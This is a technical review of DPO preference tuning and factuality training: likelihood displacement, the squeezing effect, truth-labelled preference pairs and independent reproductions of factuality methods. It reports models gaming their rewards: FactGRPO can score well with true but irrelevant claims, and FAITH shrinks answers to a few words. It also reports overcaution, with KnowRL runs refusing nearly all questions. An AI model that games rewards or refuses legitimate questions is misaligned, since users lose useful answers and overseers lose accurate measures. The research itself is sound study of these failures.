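For longer answers, displacement also depends on the representations of the text at every position. Razin and colleagues condensed this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $H_c$ for the sum of the model's representations just before each token of the chosen answer, and $H_r$ for the same sum over the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\|H_c\|^2$$

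This has the same form as the earlier expression for the chosen answer's change, but with the sign reversed and representations in place of gradients, so a higher score predicts a larger fall.

To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the answer pairs in UltraFeedback, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each set separately. The higher the scores in a set, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell. In sets with low scores, that probability rose.

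The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so two differently worded answers can be a riskier pair than two that look almost identical. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer because the score is summed over tokens, so Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version to filter data.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The most serious result comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe prompts more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and an AI judge marked which ones were refusals. A refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied, and a reward model chose between two answers of the same kind.

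On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. These pairs resemble "No over Never" because the label only marks which refusal is better, and training moved probability away from refusals as a whole. Refusal rates also dropped when the experimenters trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs in which both answers complied.

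DPO has often improved models' ability to follow general instructions, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign in that setting.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, focus on the half of the update that lowers the rejected answer's probability. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Lowering one token's log-probability lowers its score and raises the scores of all other tokens, each in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase and takes probability from nearly all the rest, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect.

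Suppose a user asks for the bandwidth of the original RTX 3060 Ti in GB/s, and the model's most probable answer is 288, which is the 4060 Ti's figure. The chosen answer is 448, which is correct, and the rejected answer is 608. In this invented example, each figure is one token, and DPO takes one large training step that changes only the last layer.

| Answer | Before | After pushing 608 down | After also pushing 448 up |
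|---|---|---|---|
| 288 (wrong, the model's favourite) | 80% | 89.0% | 63.9% |
| 448 (right, chosen) | 15% | 8.7% | 32.6% |
| 360 (wrong, unrated) | 4% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 608 (wrong, rejected) | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

In the third column, the favourite gains 9 points. The rejected answer had only 1 point to lose, so most of the gain comes from other answers, including the right one. Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected answer is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, similarly traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that teach the model little but still produce large updates.

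Ren and Sutherland tested for this effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both became less probable. To find what had become more probable instead, the researchers took the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen answer. In their main example, the average log-probability of these token sequences rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

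This shows that the model became much more confident in its favourite tokens, but it is weaker evidence about which complete answers became more probable. Each token in these sequences continues the chosen answer's text rather than the sequence's own earlier tokens, so together they don't form an answer the model would write. Eight passes is also a lot of training, since developers often make only one.

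Their explanation of hallucination mainly concerns SFT. Training a model on the answer to one question also makes that answer more probable for other questions, so the model may reuse phrases or facts from it in the wrong place. For DPO, they suggest that squeezing strengthens the model's existing biases and makes it repeat phrases. A common misconception about graphics cards could be one such bias, but they don't present evidence that squeezing makes false facts more likely.

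### Why squeezing is not the same as displacement

Displacement is an observed fall in the chosen answer's probability, and squeezing is a proposed mechanism for that fall. Some researchers use the two terms interchangeably, including Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*.

This mechanism alone can't explain why the chosen answer becomes less probable. In the last column of the bandwidth table, which includes the upward push on the chosen answer, the right answer's probability rises from 15% to 32.6%. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen answer never becomes less probable in the simplified setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed, where the representation of the prompt stays fixed, so its probability can fall only if the representations change as well.

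Their one-token experiments support the same conclusion. In OLMo 1B, "No" started with an average probability of 85%, so it was usually the model's most likely output. Its probability fell to 1%, although squeezing alone should have raised it.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that real training is more complicated than their simplified case and consider the two analyses compatible. Both effects may well occur in the same training run. For factual answers, squeezing would strengthen an error the model already favours, while a shift in representations could also promote one it rarely made before.

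Both problems may also occur outside DPO. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes squeezing to the careless use of updates that lower the probability of answers. He notes that unintended loss of alignment has also occurred with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method.

### Evidence from maths

Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may explain why several earlier studies found lower scores on maths and reasoning tests after DPO. When only a few answers are correct, almost any displacement does serious harm, because the probability moves mostly to wrong answers.

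Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested the connection more directly in *3D-Properties*. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, the degradation of training into only suppressing that answer, and the dispersion of probability to unseen answers. They point out that the loss is more sensitive to the rejected answer's probability than to the chosen one's, by a factor equal to the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected one's. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.15 and the rejected one 0.01, the factor is 15.

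That argument is weaker than it looks, because the factor disappears when one measures changes in log-probability instead. The chosen answer's probability falls only because of what the answer shares with the rejected one. Yan and colleagues also rely on this overlap, noting that the two answers often share many tokens.

They demonstrated the sequence in a small network that chose among ten answers, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. The chosen answers first gained probability and then lost it, while the two unrated answers gained. They acknowledge that training the network repeatedly on the same few pairs exaggerated the effect.

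Their experiment with real models compared sources of training pairs for maths problems. Some answers came from the model itself, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight attempts. For outside answers, they used the dataset's own solutions as the chosen answers and an older model's solutions as the rejected ones. The table shows the percentage of test solutions to which GPT-4 gave full marks.

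| Source of the training answers | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Both from the model itself | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Chosen from outside, rejected from the model | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Chosen from the model, rejected from outside | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Both from outside | 26.8 | 46.6 |

For the smaller model, DPO on the dataset's solutions and an older model's attempts cut the share of answers that earned full marks by over five percentage points. Training on its own answers worked best, and the rejected answers lost probability most slowly in that case, as the theory predicts. The larger model's results fit the theory less well, because it improved with outside answers too. Outside solutions also differ from the model's own in style and content, so displacement isn't the only possible cause of the smaller model's drop in full marks.

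Training on the model's own answers does not guarantee safety either. In the refusal experiment, the models generated both answers in every pair, and their refusal rates still fell sharply.

### Two bandwidths for the right card

Applying these findings to graphics cards is an inference, not an experimental result. Take a pair in which both answers name the right card:

- Chosen: "The RTX 3060 Ti, at 448 GB/s."
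- Rejected: "The RTX 3060 Ti, at 608 GB/s."

The texts are identical up to the figure, so the two pushes cancel until that point and the model learns nothing directly about which card is right. At the figure, training raises the probability of 448 relative to 608, but 288 could gain the most. Squeezing would raise the probability of 288 if it was already the model's most likely figure. The token lists could also raise it if they reflect the size of numbers, because the direction from 608 to 448 would then point towards smaller figures such as 288, much as the direction from "Never" to "No" pointed towards "Yes".

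Training is more likely to lower the probability of the card's name when the two answers are worded differently. Suppose the rejected answer is "It's the 3060 Ti, which reaches 608 GB/s." Lowering its probability also makes the model less likely to name the 3060 Ti in that wording, and the pair contains no answer naming the 4060 Ti whose probability would also fall. Like a pair of two refusals, this pair could shift probability to a conclusion that neither rated answer supports.

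A pair that contrasts the 3060 Ti with the 4060 Ti is safer in this respect, because training lowers the probability of the tempting wrong answer. This may be one reason DPO worked well for Gopalan and colleagues, who trained on the correct and incorrect options of exam questions.

### Filtering out similar pairs

Filtering by CHES score worked well for refusals. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

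This remedy discards at least 85% of the data. It could also remove the most informative examples, which are pairs that differ only in the fact at issue, if those pairs have high scores. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering helps outside safety training.

### Changing the loss

Another remedy is to add a supervised term that penalises the model for making the chosen answer improbable. Pal and colleagues proposed one such method, DPO-Positive (DPOP), in *Smaug* (2024). In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

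DPO-Shift instead multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, so lowering that answer's probability reduces the loss by less. The table applies both ideas to the earlier outcomes. The supervised column adds $-0.2\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$ to the DPO loss, and the DPO-Shift column uses $f=0.75$.

| Outcome | DPO | With a supervised term | DPO-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
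| Before training | 0.693 | 0.934 | 0.693 |
| Right answer triples | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.598 |
| Right answer stays the same | 0.585 | 0.825 | 0.611 |
| Right answer halves | 0.585 | 0.964 | 0.618 |

Both methods favour outcomes in which the right answer stays probable. With this supervised term, halving the right answer's probability counts as worse than not training at all, whereas under DPO-Shift it still counts as an improvement, but a smaller one.

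Yang and colleagues found that DPO-Shift made the chosen answers more probable than DPO did but reduced their lead in implicit reward, so they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. Models trained with DPO-Shift beat DPO models in the paper's head-to-head comparisons and could also beat them on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but neither test isolates factual accuracy.

Yan and colleagues tried a similar idea, Flex-DPO, which uses a smaller β for the rejected answer than for the chosen one. It outperformed standard DPO on their maths tests. In poem writing, however, lowering the rejected answer's β helped only up to a point. They attribute this to training becoming more like SFT.

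### Making the rejected answer less unlikely

Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely when DPO begins, which weakens squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model did slightly worse than one prepared in the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

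This makes sense when both answers are reasonable, as they often are in general preference data. In a factual pair, though, the rejected answer may be false, and the method would first train the model to produce it.

### Sharpness-aware training

Luo and colleagues changed how training computes each update, without changing the loss or the data. Their method first shifts the last layer's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then applies the resulting update to the original parameters. This favours solutions where small parameter changes have little effect on the loss. In their analysis, it also slows the rise in probability of the model's most likely answer.

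The analysis uses the same simplified setting as Ren and Sutherland's, so it addresses squeezing but can't fully explain displacement. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, however, the method raised the probability of the chosen answers and stopped the favourite's probability from growing. It added only 2–3% to the training time. With Pythia 2.8B, it raised the win rate over the starting model from 84.2% to 89.6% for summaries and from 70.5% to 72.3% for dialogue.

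They also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT, using a milder filter that removed half of the pairs:

| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| Sharpness-aware DPO | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Sharpness-aware DPO on filtered pairs | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The two remedies worked best together. The test percentages are consistent with a set of only 65 prompts, on which standard DPO produced one fewer refusal and the sharpness-aware version produced two more. Only the combined result is therefore clearly more than noise.

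Standard DPO lowered refusals on the training prompts by 3.5 points here, but by almost 26 points when Razin and colleagues trained the same model. The severity of displacement evidently depends on details of the training run as well as on the type of pairs.

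## What happens when preference pairs are labelled for truth

Most remedies for displacement change the loss or discard pairs. Developers can also keep the standard DPO loss and correct the labels, so that the chosen answer is never less accurate than the rejected one. This also tests why DPO makes models less accurate. Correcting the labels should stop the damage if raters' mistakes are the main cause, but help much less if the main cause is DPO's loss.

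### Labels from an automatic fact checker

In *Finetuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of labelling for truth. They had a pretrained model write several answers to prompts such as "Write a biography of Yo-Yo Ma". In each pair of answers, they used an automatic measure of truthfulness to label the one with the lower rate of factual errors as preferred, then trained the model on these labels with DPO. The method needed no human raters.

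"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" tested two ways of labelling preference pairs for truth. One checked an answer's claims against reference text. The other used no outside information and treated the model's confidence in a claim as a sign that the claim was true. On topics held back from training, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained this way had an error rate 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions.

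Meta tuned Llama-2-chat with RLHF, so the comparison is between truth labels and ordinary preference labels. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the two models also differ in training algorithm and data.

The confidence measure can discourage guesses, but it would strengthen errors that the model gives with high confidence, which can include common misconceptions. If a model favours the RTX 4060 Ti by 8 to 1 when another card is correct, the measure would mark the wrong answer as chosen.

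### Accuracy outside the training topic

Truth labels on one topic may not help with another. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained two chat models, each on about 2,700 pairs of celebrity biographies, using the biography with the higher FActScore as the chosen answer. It tested the models on new biographies and on three other tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct facts for the first two tasks and the percentage of correct answers for the others.

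| Test | Llama-3-8B, before → after DPO | With single-fact pairs added | Llama-2-7B, before → after DPO | With single-fact pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 86.4 → 91.9 | 90.7 | 82.1 → 87.4 | 88.1 |
| Open-ended topics | 69.1 → 72.3 | 69.5 | 60.4 → 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Questions with a false premise | 82.9 → 56.0 | 67.3 | 23.0 → 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Short factual questions | 74.3 → 70.2 | 77.3 | 68.1 → 65.1 | 69.6 |

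DPO worked as intended on biographies. Llama-3-8B made 3.2 errors per biography instead of 5.4 and stated slightly more correct facts. But both models got worse at short factual questions, and Llama-3-8B became much worse at spotting false premises. One question with a false premise was why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he actually won the 1921 prize.

Yuan and colleagues blame "under-alignment", meaning that training barely changed how the models behaved on other topics. In Llama-2-7B, they found that training changed fewer than a third as many tokens in answers on open-ended topics as in biographies. Under-alignment can't explain a 27-point fall on false premises, because the model's behaviour clearly changed there. A simpler possible explanation is that no biography pair rewarded the model for rejecting the premise of a request.

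The single-fact pairs came from the biographies. The researchers asked the model several times whether a statement was true and kept the statements that received conflicting replies, so each pair contrasted a right verdict with a wrong one. Adding these pairs reversed the loss on short questions and recovered part of the loss on false premises. When the researchers added more biography pairs instead, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on short questions fell sharply.

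A question about memory bandwidth is more like the short questions than like a biography, so training a model on truthful biographies prepares it poorly for such questions.

### Correcting the labels in general preference data

The most direct test of the label explanation is in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, which introduces a method called F-DPO. Its developers began with about 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a general preference dataset with labels from people and AI judges. GPT-4o-mini marked every answer as true or false. A language model also rewrote some correct answers to include two or three subtle errors while still sounding fluent and confident. After balancing, the training set had 45,000 pairs:

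- In 20,000, the chosen answer was true and the rejected one false.
- In 15,000, both were true.
- In 10,000, both were false.

F-DPO changes standard DPO in two ways. It first flips the label of any pair in which the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is true. It then adds a margin to the loss for pairs in which only the chosen answer is true. Write $d$ for how far training has moved the log-odds towards the chosen answer. The loss on such a pair is

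$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(d-\lambda)\big)$$

where λ is the margin, set to 100 in the main experiments. For all other pairs, F-DPO uses the ordinary DPO loss.

The developers trained seven models and also tested each change separately on five of them. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10, and answers below 5 counted as hallucinations. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers.

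| Model | Untuned | Standard DPO | DPO with flipped labels | DPO with the margin only | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | not tested | not tested | 11.6 |
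| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | not tested | not tested | 30.0 |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in the two that had started above 40%. The average over all seven was 22% before and after. The rates are consistent with a test of 500 prompts. If that was the test size, only the increases in Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B are larger than chance would easily explain. The large fall in Qwen3-8B is clearer than either increase. These results don't support a general rule that standard DPO makes models hallucinate more.

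F-DPO had a lower rate than standard DPO in all seven models. It also had a lower rate than the untuned model in all except Gemma-2-2B.

The "flipped labels" column is the clearest test of the labels' effect, because these models were still trained with the DPO loss. Standard DPO had made four of the five models worse. With flipped labels, each of those four had a rate below its untuned version's or within 0.2 points of it. Wrong labels therefore seem to account for most or all of the harm from standard DPO in this experiment.

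Correct labels alone did not produce large improvements, though. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, DPO with flipped labels left the hallucination rate almost the same as before any tuning. The larger reductions also required the margin.

### What a margin of 100 does to the loss

The effect of the margin depends on β, which the F-DPO paper does not state. The developers trained with the TRL library, whose *DPO Trainer* guide gives a default β of 0.1, so the following figures assume that value.

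At the start of training, $d$ is zero, so the loss on a pair with the margin is $-\log\sigma(-10)\approx 10$, compared with 0.693 under standard DPO. The pair's weight, $\sigma(\beta(\lambda-d))$, sets how strongly the pair affects the model's training. The table shows how that weight changes as the odds of the true answer improve.

| Improvement in the true answer's odds | Weight under standard DPO | Weight with a margin of 100 |
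|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.99995 |
| 8 times | 0.45 | 0.99994 |
| 485 million times ($d=20$) | 0.12 | 0.9997 |
| About $10^{43}$ times ($d=100$) | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

The margin doubles the pair's initial weight and keeps it nearly constant as the model learns the pair, whereas the weight of a pair without the margin falls. This is because the loss with the margin is almost linear in $d$ over any range that a short answer is likely to reach.

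For the correctly labelled graphics-card pair, the margin would have only a modest benefit within the pair itself, slightly more than doubling the push by the time the two cards became equally likely. The margin matters more for long answers, where $d$ can grow quickly. But an incorrect truth label also does more damage, because nothing slows training down. A push that never eases could also worsen displacement.

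This arithmetic makes the "margin only" results harder to interpret. In that version, the mislabelled pairs keep their original order, and the published formula gives them a margin of −100. Their weight then starts at about 1 in 22,000, which effectively removes them from training. If the developers' code follows the formula, the results reflect both the extra weight on correctly ordered pairs and the effective removal of incorrectly ordered ones, so they can't show what the margin does when mislabelled pairs still influence training.

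For the margin alone, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B have the same hallucination rate (15.0%), average score (7.14) and win rate over standard DPO (66%), which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

### The judge that set the labels and scored the results

GPT-4o-mini both labelled F-DPO's training data and scored the final answers. A model could therefore score better by learning to match GPT-4o-mini's judgements, including its mistakes. The developers found a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human ratings on a sample of answers. This suggests the scores are generally reliable, but training could still exploit the errors that remain.

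The judge's criteria for false answers were also broad. Its labelling instructions were to fail any answer that was vague, incomplete or unverifiable, as well as any with factual errors. At test time, it gave low factuality scores to answers that were harmful rather than untrue. In one printed example, a user asks for help breaking into encrypted government communications. The standard DPO model complies and scores 1 out of 10 for factuality, while the F-DPO model mostly refuses and scores 9. Some of the fall in "hallucinations" therefore probably comes from the model refusing more harmful requests.

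That would help explain why the differences almost vanish on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate there was 1.7% before tuning, 2.0% after standard DPO and 3.0% after F-DPO. Compared with no tuning, F-DPO lowered the rate in four of the seven models and raised it in three.

The invented errors in the data may create another shortcut. If AI-corrupted answers read differently from ordinary ones, a model can learn to avoid their style without learning which claims are true.

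TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is better evidence because it has fixed answers and doesn't rely on GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-14B picked the single correct option 50.0% of the time before tuning, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on factually correct answers alone lowered the figure to 39.3%. These results suggest that contrasting true answers with false ones helped the model recognise misconceptions, at least when it had to choose between given options.

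However, a judge that shares the misconception doesn't help. If GPT-4o-mini labelled the claim that the 4060 Ti had more raw bandwidth as true, F-DPO would flip a correct label to an incorrect one and then train on it at full weight.

### Labels for individual sentences

A single truth label for a long answer doesn't show which of its sentences are true. Suppose a chosen biography has 15 true sentences and 5 false ones, and the rejected biography has 10 of each. The label correctly favours the more accurate biography, but standard DPO still raises the probability of the 5 false sentences in the chosen answer and lowers that of the 10 true sentences in the rejected one.

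*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by checking whether each sentence is true. It rewards only the true sentences in the chosen answer and penalises only the false ones in the rejected answer. In the example, training would raise the probability of 15 true sentences, lower that of 10 false ones and ignore the other 15.

FactAlign, a method from 2024, combines labels for whole answers with labels for sentences. It uses Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from answers marked individually as good or bad instead of in pairs. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested the released model on 190 prompts in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. It averaged 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, down from 14.7 for the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model it was trained from, and 32.4 supported claims, up from 30.5. The gain did not reappear when they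 used the method to train a smaller model without the general preference data that the original had mixed in.

### Five methods under independent test

Amatya and colleagues tested FactAlign as part of a larger attempt to reproduce five methods for making models more factual. FLAME uses DPO, FactAlign uses KTO, and KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use reinforcement learning. The attempt did not include F-DPO, Mask-DPO or the method of Tian and colleagues.

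None of the five reproduced in full. FLAME came closest on accuracy. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt it with Llama-2 70B and obtained these scores for biographies:

| Version of Llama-2 70B | FActScore, original | FActScore, reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 53.9 |
| Standard SFT and standard DPO | 42.3 | 51.6 |
| Factual SFT | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Factual SFT and factual DPO (FLAME) | 47.9 | 54.2 |

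The reproduction used a different fact checker, so only the differences within each column are comparable. Standard DPO lowered the score by 2.3 points, close to the original 2.4. This is rare independent confirmation that DPO on pairs labelled for helpfulness can make a model's biographies less accurate. FLAME's advantage over standard training shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. FLAME's answers were also less helpful than reported, winning 37.7% of comparisons with the standard model instead of 51.2%. Some of that difference may come from the reward models, which the reproduction replaced because the originals are unpublished.

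Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored them the same way. For biographies, a checker called VeriScore extracted the claims from each answer and compared each claim with ten web search results.

| Method | Type of training after SFT | Correct on TruthfulQA | Claims per biography | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | none | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
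| FLAME | DPO | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | KTO | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | Reinforcement learning | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | Reinforcement learning | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | Reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

Across these and two other tests, only two improvements over the untuned model were statistically significant. Both were for biographies, after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. FAITH had a higher share of supported claims, but this means little when the average answer contains less than one claim. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness that runs from 0 to 1.

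### Rewards for length, format and brevity

Amatya and colleagues argue that training for truth can fail to make a model more truthful because the rewards favour things that are easier to produce than relevant facts. Lin and colleagues had similarly criticised standard rewards for favouring long, detailed answers when they designed FLAME.

FactGRPO's main reward is $S/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the number of claims in an answer and $S$ is the number that the evidence supports. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 and an answer with 14 claims scores 0.93. Supported claims count even if they are irrelevant. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This reply scored 0.93 on the main reward, and a separate term for relevance could add at most 0.1.

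It is less clear that training taught the model to exploit this. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, compared with 36% to 46% across all the methods that wrote long answers. The reward did not eliminate such claims, but it did not clearly make them more common.

Format mattered more when Amatya and colleagues scored every method's answers with every method's reward. FactGRPO's answers scored highest on FactGRPO's reward, but only because all the others failed its format check. On FLAME's reward, the untuned model's answers scored higher than FLAME's own.

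FAITH made the model's answers too short. Its supervised stage trained the model on the short reference answers from quiz datasets. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3, and stayed at 3 after reinforcement learning. KnowRL, also designed for short questions, made biographies longer, but a smaller share of their claims had support.

Correcting the labels is therefore not enough if an answer can score well on the measure of truth without being useful. This risk also applies to DPO pairs, because a checker that scores answers by their share of supported claims can rank a very short, safe answer above a useful paragraph.

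### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

In some explanations, DPO fails because it trains offline, on a fixed set of answers. On-policy methods train on fresh answers from the current model. In the common test, FLAME and FactAlign trained offline, and the three reinforcement learning methods trained on-policy. Neither group did better than the untuned model, and the two large drops on TruthfulQA both came from on-policy methods.

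Most of the change in each model's behaviour came from supervised fine-tuning, and the final stage of training changed little in either group. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, the final stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 percentage points and scores for long answers by less than 3 points. None of these differences was significant. For example, FLAME's DPO stage lowered its TruthfulQA accuracy from 43.1% to 42.4%.

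This is weak evidence that the choice between offline and on-policy training doesn't matter, because the five methods also differed in data, rewards and purpose. *Beyond Reasoning*, which compared the algorithms more directly, found a clear advantage for reinforcement learning in factual recall.

### How much the scores depend on the scorer

Small gains in accuracy are hard to detect because the measurements are unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted an identical list of claims less than half the time. Its lists included song titles on their own and near-duplicates, such as two versions of the claim that someone was a community leader.

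Other choices had larger effects than any of the training methods:

- Counting only relevant claims lowered the share with support by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for general instructions.
- Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered it by about 20 points. It also moved FLAME from below the untuned model to above it.
- A different AI judge changed up to a third of the marks on TruthfulQA, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did badly.

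The common test was limited to one 8-billion-parameter model, one training run per method, and updates to small add-on sets of parameters called adapters. FactGRPO received about a tenth of its published amount of training. FLAME was at a particular disadvantage because its central idea is that a model should learn from its own factual answers, and here the 8B model learned from answers that Llama-2 70B had written.

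The common test therefore shows that these recipes don't transfer easily to a new model on a small budget. It isn't strong evidence against truth labels in general, especially since FLAME's advantage on biographies survived at about half its original size when the model and most of the recipe stayed the same.

### Fact checkers with access to search

A checker that looks up evidence, such as VeriScore, avoids the biggest weakness of F-DPO's labels, their dependence on one AI model's knowledge, but it can reject claims that have support. Two members of Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims using the search results and Wikipedia passages. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections, finding support for the other 35%.

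Such a checker is good at confirming claims but much less reliable at ruling them out. If it were used to label preference pairs, it would rarely reward an outright falsehood, but it would often penalise true statements whose evidence is hard to find. Models trained on its labels might come to favour well-documented facts. The effect depends on the checker's source, since Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the biography claims that web search supported.

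The graphics-card question is relatively easy to label for truth because both specifications are public. A checker that retrieves them can determine which answer is correct with one comparison, though it would still have to distinguish raw bandwidth from the "effective" figure in Nvidia's article.

### Letting the model decline

If a model doesn't know a fact, the best label can't make it recall one. The alternative is to reward it for saying so. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, attempting an answer earns on average

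$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1$$

which is more than 1 only if $p$ is above two thirds. A model that picks the right graphics card one time in nine would earn −0.67 by answering, so it does better to decline.

The model can learn to decline too many questions. Four of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL training runs ended with the model refusing 97–100% of questions. A fifth, with a preliminary SFT stage and a lower learning rate, kept refusals near 0.2%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the released KnowRL model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But its refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500 questions.

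Counting right, wrong and declined answers separately avoids this trap. These are the results of the common test for 1,000 SimpleQA questions:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 34 | 154 | 812 |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 |

FLAME gave 37 fewer wrong answers than the untuned model and only two fewer right ones, a useful improvement that its overall accuracy doesn't show. This improvement didn't come from DPO, because FLAME's supervised stage alone had already cut the wrong answers to 111. FactGRPO gave 18 more right answers but also 380 more wrong ones.

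Refusing a whole question also withholds any part of the answer the model knows. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to split its answer into claims and state its confidence in each. They used DPO only to improve these confidence levels. The two answers in each pair made the same claims, but the chosen one stated more suitable confidence in them, judged against retrieved evidence. A reinforcement learning stage then gave the model 0.4 points for each true claim and −0.6 for each false one, so a claim was worth making only if it was more than 60% likely to be true. The finished system can drop claims below a chosen confidence level.

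| Stage | Correct claims in biographies |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | 45.7% |
| After SFT | 51.5% |
| After reinforcement learning for format and relevance | 49.2% |
| After DPO on confidence | 64.7% |
| After reinforcement learning for accuracy | 65.9% |

The DPO stage brought the largest gain. As in the graphics-card pair, the two answers in each pair differed only in the property that mattered. Since the pairs didn't teach new facts, much of the gain may come from the model leaving out claims it had learned to doubt.

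The trained model's stated confidence was still far from reliable. In biographies, it differed from actual accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points after all the training, compared with 12 for the untuned model. A confidence threshold also doesn't remove false claims to which the model assigns high confidence. If it assigns 90% confidence to the claim that the 4060 Ti has more raw bandwidth, that claim stays in the answer.
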